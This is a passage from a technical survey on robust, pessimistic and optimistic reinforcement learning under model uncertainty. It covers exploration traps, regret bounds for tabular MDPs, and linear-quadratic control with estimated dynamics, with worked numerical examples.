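They prove that the exact robust solutions converge to the decision of a planner who knows the true probabilities. Solving each round's robust problem exactly can be slow, so their algorithm lets the adversary make one small adjustment per round and then solves an ordinary planning problem against it. The average difference in worst-case cost between the algorithm's solutions and the exact robust solutions shrinks like $\ln T/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. With two scenarios, interval uncertainty sets, and costs between 0 and 1, their bound on this difference is 0.86 after 10,000 rounds and 0.12 after a million, so the bound is informative only for long runs.

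A designer can guard against both limited data and change by adding a shrinking radius to a fixed one. Suppose $p$ may fall by 0.06 at deployment. The two-route agent then subtracts both 0.06 and the Hoeffding half-width from the observed rate. With an observed rate of 0.6, it takes the uncertain route after about 1,150 trips instead of 185. From then on it has no gap in the training environment, and it still earns 0.54 if $p$ falls by 0.06.

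## Agents that collect their own data

Suppose the agent in the two-route problem has to collect its own data and plans for the worst case. Before the first trip, its range for $p$ runs from 0 to 1, so the worst case on the uncertain route is 0 and the agent takes the safe route. It learns nothing about $p$ from that trip, so it takes the safe route on every later trip too. With $p = 0.6$ it loses 0.1 per trip forever, although its range contains the true value. Starting with some data may not help. If 60 of 100 logged trips on the uncertain route succeeded, the bottom of the range is 0.46, which is still too low for the agent to choose that route. It therefore adds nothing to the log, and the bottom of the range never rises.

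An optimistic agent compares the top of its range with 0.5. With $p = 0.6$, the top almost never falls below 0.5, so the agent takes the uncertain route from the start and loses nothing. If $p$ is below 0.5, the optimistic agent also makes a mistake by taking the uncertain route, but doing so produces the data that corrects it. The table assumes a 95% Hoeffding interval and an observed rate equal to $p$.

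| $p$ | Loss per try | Tries before the agent stops | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 47 | 9.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 185 | 18.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 738 | 36.9 |

If the interval has to hold after every trip, the agent needs 293 tries at $p = 0.4$ instead of 185. The two kinds of mistake lead to equal losses at first. After 50 trips, a robust agent at $p = 0.6$ and an optimistic one at $p = 0.4$ have each lost 5. After 10,000 trips, the robust agent has lost 1,000 and the optimistic one only 18.5.

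Song and colleagues call the robust agent's situation a *self-confirming trap*, and they show that an agent can fall into it even if it thinks a gamble will probably succeed. Their example can be pictured as an agent that starts with two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is. The other gives no reward and leads to one of two rooms, which reveals whether the world is good or bad. In either room, the agent can collect 0.5 per step or open a door, which leads to a reward of 1 per step forever in the good world and to no reward in the bad one.

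Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent gives the good world a probability of 0.7 but judges every action by the 30th percentile of its possible values. For the door, that percentile is 0, so the agent sees no reason to open it or to enter a room, and it stays at the start. Its value there is 5, while the optimal value in the good world is 8.1, so its gap is 3.1 at every step. Entering a room would have reduced its return by at most 0.5, but the agent stays because its planner assumes that it will know no more in the room than at the start.

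### How optimism bounds regret

If only the final policy matters, an agent can explore optimistically and output a robust policy, as Suilen and colleagues' agent does. Regret also includes what the agent loses while learning, and a short proof shows that optimism keeps this loss small.

Let $U_k$ be the best-case value of the agent's optimistic policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. As in the certificate that needs no oracle, $U_k$ is at least $V^*$ if the set contains the true dynamics, so

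$$V^* - V^{\pi_k} \;\le\; U_k - V^{\pi_k}.$$

Both values on the right belong to the same policy, so the gap is at most the amount by which the agent overestimates its own policy. By the simulation lemma, this is a sum of one-step errors along the path that the policy takes in the true environment:

$$V^* - V^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_k(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

Here the width $w_k(s,a)$ is the most by which the agent can overestimate the expected value of the next state.

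The central bound for robust planning on a fixed dataset has almost the same form, but it sums the radii along the path of the *optimal* policy. A robust agent that collects its own data may never take that path, so those radii may never shrink. The optimistic bound sums widths along the agent's own path, so an agent with a large gap must be visiting pairs with large widths, and each visit shrinks those widths.

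Suppose the width of a pair is $c/\sqrt n$ at its $n$th visit. Over $N$ visits, the widths add up to at most

$$c\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right) \le 2c\sqrt N.$$

In $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the agent makes $T = HK$ visits to $SA$ state-action pairs. The bound on its total regret is largest when it spreads these visits evenly across the pairs, so the regret is at most $2c\sqrt{SAT}$.

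For the two-route problem, the argument gives a regret of at most $5.4\sqrt K$ after $K$ trips, or 543 after 10,000. A direct calculation lowers this to $1.36\sqrt K$, or 136. If a route loses $\Delta$ per try, the agent tries it about $1.84/\Delta^2$ times and loses $1.84/\Delta$ in total, unless the trips run out first. The regret is largest when $\Delta = 1.36/\sqrt K$. The earlier two-point argument shows that no agent can keep its regret below the order of $\sqrt K$ in every environment.

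### Reaching the limit from the first episode

The size of $c$ depends on how the agent measures its uncertainty. UCRL2, an algorithm from 2010, plans optimistically over an L1 ball around each estimated distribution. It works in environments without episodes, and its regret over $T$ steps is of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, where $D$ is the diameter. The table compares L1 balls with two refinements in an episodic problem whose dynamics may differ from step to step. The last column gives the average gap per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, for 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes. The largest possible gap is 10.

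| Measure of uncertainty | Regret | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball around each distribution | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 4.5 |
| Hoeffding interval for the next state's value | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1.0 |
| Interval that uses the variance of that value | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | 0.32 |

The refinements are the same ones that removed the factor $S$ and a factor of the horizon when the agent had a simulator. UCBVI, published in 2017, was the first algorithm to reach the rate in the last row. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated value instead of searching a set of dynamics. *Posterior sampling* explores without a bonus. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one set of dynamics from its posterior and acts optimally for that draw, so it sometimes tries an action it knows little about because the action looks good under that draw. Song and colleagues quote a regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$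 for this method, which is also $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. This is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so it does not bound the regret in each one.

The matching lower bound is of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\right\}.$$

The second term is the most an agent can lose in $K$ episodes. UCBVI's regret also contains a large term of order $S^2AH^3$ that does not grow with $K$, so the algorithm matches the lower bound only after about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is 40 million in the example. Later algorithms reduced this *burn-in* to 400,000 episodes.

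Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, modified an existing optimistic algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, and proved that its regret matches the lower bound for every number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The proof is harder than with a simulator or a fixed dataset because what the agent has already observed affects which data it collects next. Earlier proofs for agents that estimate the dynamics required far more than $S^2$ samples.

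The result also implies that the agent finds a policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. This is the same order as with a simulator, so having to travel to a state to sample it does not change the rate.

The logarithms still matter for any realistic number of episodes, because the regret bound contains $\ln^5(SAHK/\delta)$ under the square root. In the example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a leading constant of 1, the bound falls below the trivial bound $HK$ only after about 50 billion episodes. Zhang and colleagues also prove bounds for easier environments. In a deterministic environment, the regret is at most of order $SAH^2$ (10,000 in the example), regardless of the number of episodes.

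### Learning about one action from another

An agent that avoids an action can still learn about it if its other actions provide information about it. Sun, Qi and Shen (2025) build a robust agent on this idea in *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*. They give the agent a short list of candidate models, called prototypes, and assume that one of them is the true model. Their motivating example is breast cancer screening, where a local hospital's data, a national institute's model and an international meta-analysis may each lead to a different schedule.

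An episode passes through $L$ layers of states, and each layer has its own list of candidates. In every episode, the agent does the following:

1. In each layer, it finds the state-action pair with the most samples, $N$.
2. It drops every candidate whose next-state distribution for that pair is too far from the observed frequencies. The limit on the L1 distance is $\sqrt{4S'\ln(3LK/\delta)/N}$, where $S'$ is the number of states in the next layer and $K$ the planned number of episodes.
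3. It computes the robust policy for the remaining candidates. The adversary may pick a different candidate for each pair.
4. It follows this policy for one episode and updates its counts.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never drops the true model, so the promised value is a lower bound on the policy's true value in every episode.

The trap disappears if we also assume that, for some constant $\kappa$, any candidate within an L1 distance $u$ of the truth at one state-action pair is within $\kappa u$ of it at every other pair in the same layer. A candidate that is wrong at one pair is then wrong at every pair in that layer, so every action there gives evidence against it.

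The two-route problem violates this assumption. Suppose the candidates are $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.4$. The safe route has the same outcomes under both, so trips on it can never rule either out, and the robust agent stays trapped there. Now suppose the weather affects both routes. The safe route still always gives a reward of 0.5, but it ends at a sunny place with probability $p$ and at a rainy one otherwise, so trips on it reveal $p$. If 60% of them end at the sunny place and the agent plans for 10,000 trips with $\delta = 0.05$, it drops the candidate $p = 0.4$ after 1,400 trips and switches to the uncertain route. Its regret is 140 instead of 1,000.

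Sun and colleagues state that the regret over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\kappa L^2\sqrt{4SAK\ln\frac{3LK}{\delta}},$$

where $S$ counts the states in all layers. This is ordinary regret against the oracle, not robust regret. The proof, in the longer version of the paper, *Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (2024), supports a weaker result. The most-sampled pair in a layer is only sure to have $N \ge t/(S_lA)$ samples after $t$ episodes, where $S_l$ is the size of the layer, and the printed bound loses the factor $S_l$ along the way. Restoring it replaces $S$ by the product of the sizes of two neighbouring layers. If all layers are equally large, this product is about $S^2/L^2$.

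Even as printed, the bound does not show that the candidates help. With layers of equal size, the best general algorithms achieve regret of order $L\sqrt{SAK}$ without candidates, which is smaller by a factor of $\kappa L$. Another theorem does show a benefit, because it proves that the agent eventually drops every wrong candidate. From then on the agent follows the optimal policy and its regret stops growing.

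That theorem has a mistake in its threshold. Let $h$ be the smallest L1 distance, over all pairs, between a wrong candidate and the truth. The theorem says that only the true model remains after

$$\frac{8S^2A\ln(3LK/\delta)}{h}$$

episodes. But the proof needs the limit in step 2 to fall below $h/2$, and that limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, so the number of episodes has to grow like $1/h^2$. Working through the proof gives $16S_lS_{l+1}A\ln(3LK/\delta)/h^2$, which is at most $4S^2A\ln(3LK/\delta)/h^2$ because two layers cannot contain more than $S$ states between them. The printed number is large enough if $h$ is at least 0.5. At $h = 0.1$ it can be too small by a factor of 5. No better proof could rescue the $1/h$, since telling two distributions apart at a distance $h$ takes on the order of $1/h^2$ samples.

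Sun and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 5 by 4 cells. The agent travels from the lower left corner to the upper right, and in each cell it chooses to go up or right. A move succeeds with an unknown probability and otherwise goes the other way. Three cells along the way pay rewards of 5, 3 and 1. They compared four agents and averaged over 100 simulations:

- the robust agent;
- an agent that picks the candidate closest to the observed frequencies at the most-sampled pair and follows its optimal policy;
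- a variant of that agent that compares the candidates at all pairs in a layer;
- UCBVI, which does not use the candidates.

In the first experiments, the candidates differed by a fixed amount, which satisfies the assumption. With 4 candidates, all three agents that used them learned much faster than UCBVI. With 10 candidates, the robust agent and the first closest-candidate agent still did better than UCBVI. The robust agent did best in the early episodes in both cases. The closest-candidate agent has the same regret bound as the robust agent, so caution does not explain why these agents learned quickly, but the closest-candidate agent has no lower bound on its performance while it learns.

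The assumption fails when the candidates are random. With 4 random candidates, the robust agent had better policies than UCBVI and the first closest-candidate agent for the first 2,000 episodes, and its performance fluctuated less. The variant that compares all pairs never reached the optimal policy. With 10 random candidates, all three beat UCBVI for the first 400 episodes, but UCBVI often converged faster and was slightly ahead after 2,000 episodes.

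The elimination rule helps to explain why UCBVI overtakes the robust agent. Among nine wrong candidates with random success probabilities, the closest to the truth for a given action typically differs from it by about 0.05. In the first layer, with 10,000 planned episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the published rule needs about 12,300 samples of the action to drop such a candidate. Until the rule drops it, the candidate can keep the robust agent cautious, because it may be badly wrong about the other action. UCBVI starts with more to learn, but wrong candidates don't slow its learning.

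The truth may also be missing from the list. The agent could then settle on a wrong candidate or drop them all. Adding candidates makes this less likely, but it also tends to reduce $h$ and slow the elimination.

### Caution with an exploration bonus

Optimism can lead an agent into mistakes it cannot undo. This weakness is hidden in episodic settings, because every episode gives the agent a fresh start. Song and colleagues give an example without restarts. A safe action gives a reward of, say, 0.3 per step. A risky one leads to a reward of 1 per step forever with probability 0.7 and to a penalty of 1 per step forever otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that plans with the average forecasts 3.6 for the risky action and 3 for the safe one, so it takes the risk. In 30% of cases it is trapped with a gap of 12. A cautious agent takes the safe action and has a gap of 6 in the other 70% of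 cases. Its average gap is larger, 4.2 against 3.6, but it avoids the worst outcome.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that becomes less cautious as its posterior narrows. At each step of value iteration, the agent computes the expected next value under the different dynamics its posterior allows and averages the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. At a risk level of 0.9, it averages the worst 10%. Wang and Zhou prove that, for large samples, the resulting forecast falls below the true value by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the total number of samples. In a single step, a risk level of 0.9 lowers the forecast by about 1.75 standard errors.

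Because this measure only lowers the forecast, an agent that follows the exact solution can fall into the trap. Wang and Zhou therefore compute the measure from a few random posterior samples. In their analysis of single-decision problems, they use ten samples at level 0.9, which makes the measure the lowest of the ten. In the two-route problem with a uniform prior, the lowest of ten draws exceeds 0.5 about once in 1,000 trips, so the agent eventually tries the uncertain route. If that first try fails, the agent waits about a million trips before trying again. At level 0 the agent uses a single draw, and the method is ordinary posterior sampling, which tries the uncertain route on the first trip half the time.

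Their main bound for single-decision problems, of order $\sqrt T\ln T$, compares the agent with the best *cautious* choice given its current posterior. Under this comparison the wait is not a loss, because the cautious choice is the safe route. According to Song and colleagues, the regret analysis for full MDPs relies on an added exploration bonus that is largest when the agent has little data. Wang and Zhou's agent is therefore least cautious at the start, when its estimates are least reliable.

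### A schedule from pessimism to optimism

Song and colleagues reverse this order. Their agent also keeps a posterior over the dynamics, but at each step of value iteration it keeps a percentile of the expected next value:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\, q_\alpha\!\left(\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\right)\right\},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile over the posterior for that pair. Lobo and colleagues use the same update with a low percentile on fixed datasets. A high percentile makes the agent optimistic, so one number covers the whole range of attitudes. If 60 of 100 trips on the uncertain route paid and the prior is uniform, the 10th percentile of $p$ is about 0.54 and the 90th about 0.66.

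For a fixed policy and large samples, Song and colleagues prove that the percentile shifts the forecast of the next value by an average of

$$z_\alpha\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, $n$ the number of samples of the pair, and $z_\alpha$ the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. The shift is negative below the median, zero at the median and positive above it. At the 10th percentile on the uncertain route, it is $-0.063$ after 100 trips and $-0.0063$ after 10,000. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps following the policy and visits every state in a steady proportion of steps, so it does not apply to an action that the agent has stopped taking.

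The percentile also gives a lower bound on performance, but the bound holds with high probability only if the percentile is very low. With 20 states, the agent has to use the 0.26th percentile at every step to be 95% sure, under its posterior, that a policy earns at least its forecast from every state. The most cautious setting in the experiments is the 20th percentile, for which the same theorem guarantees a probability of only 2.8% with 16 states, although the true probability may be much higher.

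The agent recomputes its policy at the start of each *pseudo-episode*, which ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. In pseudo-episode $k$, the percentile for a pair is

$$\alpha_k(s,a) = \max\left\{1 - \beta\, r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k},\;\; \alpha_{\min}\right\},$$

where $r_k(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair relative to the average pair, $\beta$ sets the strength of the caution, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is its limit. Early on, all pairs have similar counts and the fraction is large, so the percentile sits at the limit. It then rises first for the pairs that the agent has neglected.

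This change is uneven across state-action pairs. In one experiment, with 16 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.8$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.2$, a run of 4,500 steps contains about 900 pseudo-episodes. A pair with an average number of visits stays at the 20th percentile for the whole run and would need about 17,000 pseudo-episodes to leave it. The percentile for an action that the agent has never tried passes the median after about 125 pseudo-episodes. The agent therefore becomes optimistic about neglected actions but stays cautious about familiar ones, where caution reduces return only slightly because the posterior is narrow.

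Song and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over the prior. With $\alpha_{\min}$ fixed and without logarithms, it is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta SA\sqrt T}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

after $T$ steps, provided that $T \ge S^2A$. The second term is the price of early caution. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$, it has the same order as the first. The best possible regret in discounted problems is of order $\sqrt{SAT/(1-\gamma)^3}$, according to *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023). The first term exceeds this by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$, although it bounds an average over environments and not the worst one.

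Their second bound limits how much guaranteed performance the agent loses by exploring. The regret here is the gap between the agent's policy and the most cautious policy, which is optimal at percentile $\alpha_{\min}$, with both evaluated at that percentile. It also grows like $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^2$ and depends on $\beta$ only through logarithms. The benchmark resembles the one for robust regret, but its uncertainty shrinks as the data accumulate.

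The bounds are nearly uninformative about the experiments, because the experiments use much more caution than the theory recommends. In the problem with 16 states and 4 actions, the recommended level, $1/\sqrt{SA}$, is 0.125, but the agent used 10. At that setting, with the published constants, the second term of the first bound is about 20 million after 4,500 steps, while the largest possible regret is 22,500.

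The first experiments used RiverSwim, where the agent starts at the left end of a chain of 6 or 10 states. It can collect a reward of 0.005 there or swim against the current towards a reward at the other end. Over 100 runs, the agent with the schedule had lower regret than posterior sampling on both chains and reached the right end earlier. Song and colleagues also ran agents with fixed percentiles. On the short chain, the agent at the 10th percentile stayed near the start, while the agent at the 50th reached the right end more often. On the long chain, the agents at the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles all stayed near the start, and their regret grew almost in proportion to time.

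The median fails even though it is neither pessimistic nor optimistic, because an agent that is unlucky early on stops collecting the data that would correct its estimate. In the two-route problem with a uniform prior, the median of $p$ is at least 0.5 as long as the uncertain route has succeeded at least as often as it has failed. The agent takes that route until failures first outnumber successes, and then never again. With $p = 0.6$, it abandons the route in two out of three runs.

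Exploration is risky in the second environment, a version of the four-by-four FrozenLake grid described earlier. It has a shortcut that sends the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, and each attempt to leave the hole succeeds one time in five. Posterior sampling sometimes draws dynamics in which the shortcut looks safe, and it had higher regret than the agent with the schedule, measured against either benchmark. The agents with fixed percentiles also had lower ordinary regret than posterior sampling. Among them, the 30th percentile generally did better than the median, but the 10th was sometimes worse than the 30th, so too much caution can reduce reward even when exploration is risky. The agent with the schedule generally had the highest 10th-percentile value under its own posterior.

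The comparison leaves out UCBVI and every other agent that explores with explicit bonuses, so it does not show whether agents that start cautious do better than agents that start optimistic. Song and colleagues also chose $\beta$ separately for each environment, 5 for the short chain and 10 for the others. That choice seems to matter little, since raising $\beta$ from 5 to 15 on FrozenLake without the shortcut changed the final regret by only 3%.

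## Continuous control with estimated dynamics

In the two-route problem, a wrong estimate either changes the agent's decision or costs nothing. An agent that steers a motor or heats a building chooses from a continuous range of actions, so every error in its estimated dynamics shifts the action a little. The standard problem for studying what these shifts cost is the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). The next state is linear in the current state $x_t$ and the control $u_t$, plus random noise $w_t$:

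$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

The cost of each step is $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, which penalises being far from zero and using the controls. The agent knows $Q$ and $R$ but not $A$ and $B$. It tries to minimise the average cost per step over an infinite horizon, and its gap is its average cost minus the oracle's.

The oracle knows $A$ and $B$ and solves the *Riccati equation*

$$P = Q + A^\top PA - A^\top PB\,(R + B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

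The solution $P$ defines the value function $x^\top Px$, which is the extra cost of starting at $x$ instead of at zero. The best control is $u = -Kx$, where the *gain* is $K = (R + B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA$.

### One state and one control

For a scalar system with $a = b = 1$, unit costs and noise of variance 1, the Riccati equation reduces to $P^2 = P + 1$, so $P = 1.618$ and the optimal gain is $1.618/2.618 = 0.618$. Under this control, the next state is 0.382 times the current one plus noise, and the average cost is $P = 1.618$.

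If the agent knows $b$ but estimates $a$ as 1.1, solving the Riccati equation with that estimate gives a gain of 0.703. On the true system, this gain has a cost per step 0.0209 above the optimum. An estimate of 1.05 gives a gain of 0.660 and an excess cost of 0.0052, so halving the estimation error cuts the excess cost to about a quarter.

An identity used by Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, explains why. For a gain $k$ in the one-dimensional problem,

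$$\text{gap} = (R + b^2P)\,(k - K)^2\,\Sigma(k),$$

where $\Sigma(k)$ is the long-run variance of the state under $k$. The cost curve is flat at the optimal gain, so a small error in the gain has only a second-order effect. The error in the gain is roughly proportional to the error in the model, and here the gap is about 2.1 times the squared error in $a$. If the agent fits $a$ by least squares to $n$ steps of well-controlled data, the squared error averages about $0.85/n$ and the gap about $1.8/n$. That is 0.018 after 100 steps and 0.00018 after 10,000.

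### Is the robust controller slower?

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analysed a cautious agent. It runs $N$ short experiments with random controls, fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares, and bounds the errors of both estimates. The exact worst-case problem is hard to compute, so the agent minimises an upper bound instead:

$$\sqrt{\text{true cost}} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{\text{cost under the estimated model}}}{1 - h}.$$

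Here $h$ bounds how strongly the feedback loop can amplify the model error. If $h$ is below 1 and the error bounds hold, the controller stabilises the true system. Dean and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. Two years later, Mania and colleagues proved a rate of $1/N$ for the plug-in controller, once the model error is small enough.

Both are upper bounds, so they do not show that the robust controller is slower. The one-dimensional problem can be solved directly. Suppose the estimate of $a$ is exactly right but the agent allows for an error of ±0.1. A larger $a$ makes disturbances die out more slowly, so the worst case is $a = 1.1$. The robust controller is therefore the optimal controller for $a = 1.1$, with the gap of 0.0209 found above. The agent's promised cost is 1.774, which exceeds the optimum by 0.156. The table also shows the method of Dean and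 colleagues, restricted to controls of the form $u = -kx$, for which their theorem still holds.

| Radius around $a = 1$ | Exact robust controller: promised gap | Exact robust controller: true gap | Dean and colleagues: guaranteed gap | Dean and colleagues: true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.0209 | 3.68 | 0.085 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.0052 | 1.57 | 0.024 |
| 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.0013 | 0.72 | 0.0066 |

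Each time the radius halves, the guaranteed gap halves, but the true gap shrinks to about a quarter. The slow rate in this problem comes from the proof, which bounds the controller's actual performance by the performance the agent can guarantee, as the central bound for fixed datasets does. That guarantee improves only in proportion to the radius.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a $1/N$ rate for a robust controller in any number of dimensions. This controller minimises the worst-case *gap* over the confidence set, so the theorem does not cover the controller of Dean and colleagues, which minimises the worst-case cost. The bound also has a larger constant than the bound for the plug-in controller. With three states and three controls there are 18 unknown entries, and if the loss depends mainly on one combination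 of them, the robust bound can be up to 18 times larger. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that some difference of this kind is unavoidable, but they have no lower bound.

In the one-dimensional problem, the exact robust controller with a 95% interval always plans for a value about two standard errors above the estimate. In large samples, its average gap is therefore nearly five times the plug-in controller's, but both gaps shrink at the same rate.

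*The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) also bounds the gap between a robust controller and an oracle that knows the true distribution of the uncertainty. The gap grows at most linearly with the radius of the Wasserstein ball when the radius is small, and at most quadratically when it is larger. The actual gap may shrink faster than this bound as the radius decreases.

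### What caution buys

The plug-in controller's fast rate starts only when the model error is small. In the unit problem, the theorem of Mania and colleagues multiplies the squared error in $P$ by about 1.35 million, and it applies only if that error is below about 0.0009. The robust controller's guarantee covers errors in $a$ and $b$ of up to 0.076. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) later reduced the plug-in controller's factor to about 6,700, multiplying the squared model error, but the true factor is 2.1.

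These constants exaggerate the danger in the unit problem, where any estimate of $a$ between 0 and 2.35 gives a stable system. In other problems, a small estimation error can leave the system unstable. Fujinami and colleagues give an example with $a = 1.05$, $b = 1$ and a control cost of 1,000. Without control, the state grows by 5% per step. The optimal gain is only 0.106 because the control cost is high. If the agent estimates $a$ as 1.01, it uses a gain of 0.042, so the state still grows by about 0.75% per step and the average cost is infinite.

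An agent that allows for an error of 0.05 plans for $a = 1.06$ and uses a gain of 0.124. Its average cost is 114.8, 2% above the optimum of 112.4. Planning for the worst case raises the gain, which is safer because too much control increases the cost only slightly, while too little can make the system unstable and the cost unbounded.

Dean and colleagues tested their method on a similar system with three states. Each state grows by 1% per step and slightly affects its neighbours, and the objective penalises control a thousand times as heavily as deviation. After 60 experiments of six steps each, the plug-in controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of 100 runs, with no warning of failure in the others. The robust method indicates when the uncertainty is too large for it to find a solution.

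When the plug-in controller stabilised the system, it often did better than the robust ones. Dean and colleagues also tried a version that minimised the cost under the estimated model, requiring only that the controller stabilise every plausible model. Its gap was nearly ten times smaller than the full robust method's. According to Mania and colleagues, this is because the stability requirement no longer restricts the choice of controller once the estimates are good, so the method outputs the plug-in controller.

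Fujinami and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same system with 500 random seeds and added *domain randomization*, which minimises the average cost over many plausible models. Both the robust controller and domain randomization needed fewer experiments than the plug-in controller to stabilise the system. With more data, domain randomization matched the plug-in controller's rate, but the robust controller did not.

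Fragile control problems are harder when the agent sees only noisy measurements of the state. For this setting, *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the extra cost of any method that learns a linear controller from a fixed dataset. The bound implies that the agent needs a great deal of data on classic examples in which a tiny model error ruins the controller. The results nevertheless suggest that the plug-in controller is asymptotically optimal.

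### Learning while controlling

An agent that controls the system while learning can fall into a version of the exploration trap. If it always uses the gain 0.618, the next state is $(a - 0.618b)$ times the current one plus noise, so the agent can learn only that combination of $a$ and $b$ from the data. A system with $a = 1.124$ and $b = 1.2$ has the same value, 0.382, and produces the same data. The optimal gain for that system is 0.655, so the agent would lose 0.0052 per step there and could not detect the loss from its data.

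The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the control. In the unit problem, noise with variance $s^2$ costs $2.618\,s^2$ per step, and the hidden error then shrinks like $1/(s\sqrt t)$. The best amount of noise depends on how the agent's gap responds to that error. Over $T$ steps, and without constants, the two cases are

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt T}{s} + Ts^2}_{\text{gap linear in the error}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{s^2} + Ts^2}_{\text{gap quadratic in the error}}.$$

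With a million steps, the best variance in the first case is about $T^{-1/3} = 0.01$, and each term is 10,000. In the second case the best variance is $T^{-1/2} = 0.001$, and each term is 1,000.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, followed the first calculation. Their agent starts with a controller known to stabilise the system, recomputes a robust controller in epochs that double in length, and lowers the noise variance like $T^{-1/3}$. Its regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. They proved that their algorithm cannot do better, since the noise alone adds that much regret. Setting the noise according to the loose bound on the robust controller's gap therefore increased the agent's actual regret. In their simulations, the regret was still comparable to that of optimistic and posterior-sampling agents, and the current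 controller's long-run cost was consistently lower.

The quadratic bound of Mania and colleagues justifies less noise and gives a regret of order $\sqrt T$. Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate for systems with unknown $A$ and $B$. With $d_x$ states and $d_u$ controls, the best possible regret is of order

$$\sqrt{d_u^2\,d_x\,T}$$

apart from logarithms, and a plug-in controller with added noise achieves it. Their lower bound uses alternatives like the one with $b = 1.2$. To earn near-optimal rewards in all of them, the agent has to tell them apart, and it can do that only by departing from the controls that look optimal. Optimism reaches $\sqrt T$ too, as *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) shows again with a bonus for uncertainty, but it cannot improve the rate. Simple noise works here because the dynamics are the same linear function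 everywhere, so the agent has no distant states that it must reach first.

For the unit problem, a rough calculation with the best noise schedule gives a regret of about $2\sqrt T$, or 200 after 10,000 steps. This regret would be hard to detect in one run, because the oracle's total cost over those steps has a standard deviation of about 265.

The survey *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) points out that regret also does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. A total regret of 100 could come from a regret of 0.01 on each of 10,000 steps, or from a single episode in which the state nearly diverged.

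Requiring an initial stabilising controller is restrictive in unstable systems. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) removes this requirement for an agent that only has to find a good final gain. Its algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal gain with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Because the cost is flat at the optimum, a gain error of $\varepsilon$ raises the cost by only about $\varepsilon^2$.

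### When regret can be logarithmic

The $\sqrt T$ limit depends on there being alternative dynamics that ordinary control can't distinguish from the true ones and that require a different controller. If the agent in the unit problem knows $b$, it can learn $a$ from ordinary control without adding noise. The gap after $t$ steps is then about $1.8/t$, and the regret grows like $1.8\ln T$, which is about 17 after 10,000 steps.

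*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) turned this distinction into a general condition. Controller identifiability holds if every small change to the model that is undetectable under the optimal control also leaves the optimal gain unchanged. The paper considers systems within a distance of order $T^{-1/4}$ of a known one. At that distance, an agent that never adapts has a gap of order $T^{-1/2}$ per step and a regret of order $\sqrt T$. If the condition holds, an adaptive agent can reduce the regret to $\ln T$. If it fails, no agent can improve on $\sqrt T$ in the worst case.

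When control costs are positive and $A$ is invertible, the condition requires that the agent can identify every unknown parameter. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) shows that the condition is weaker when control costs are zero. In the one-dimensional problem with zero control cost, the optimal gain is $a/b$, which cancels the current state completely. The only parameter changes the agent cannot detect multiply $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, which leaves the gain unchanged. The agent therefore never learns $a$ or $b$ separately, and does not need to.

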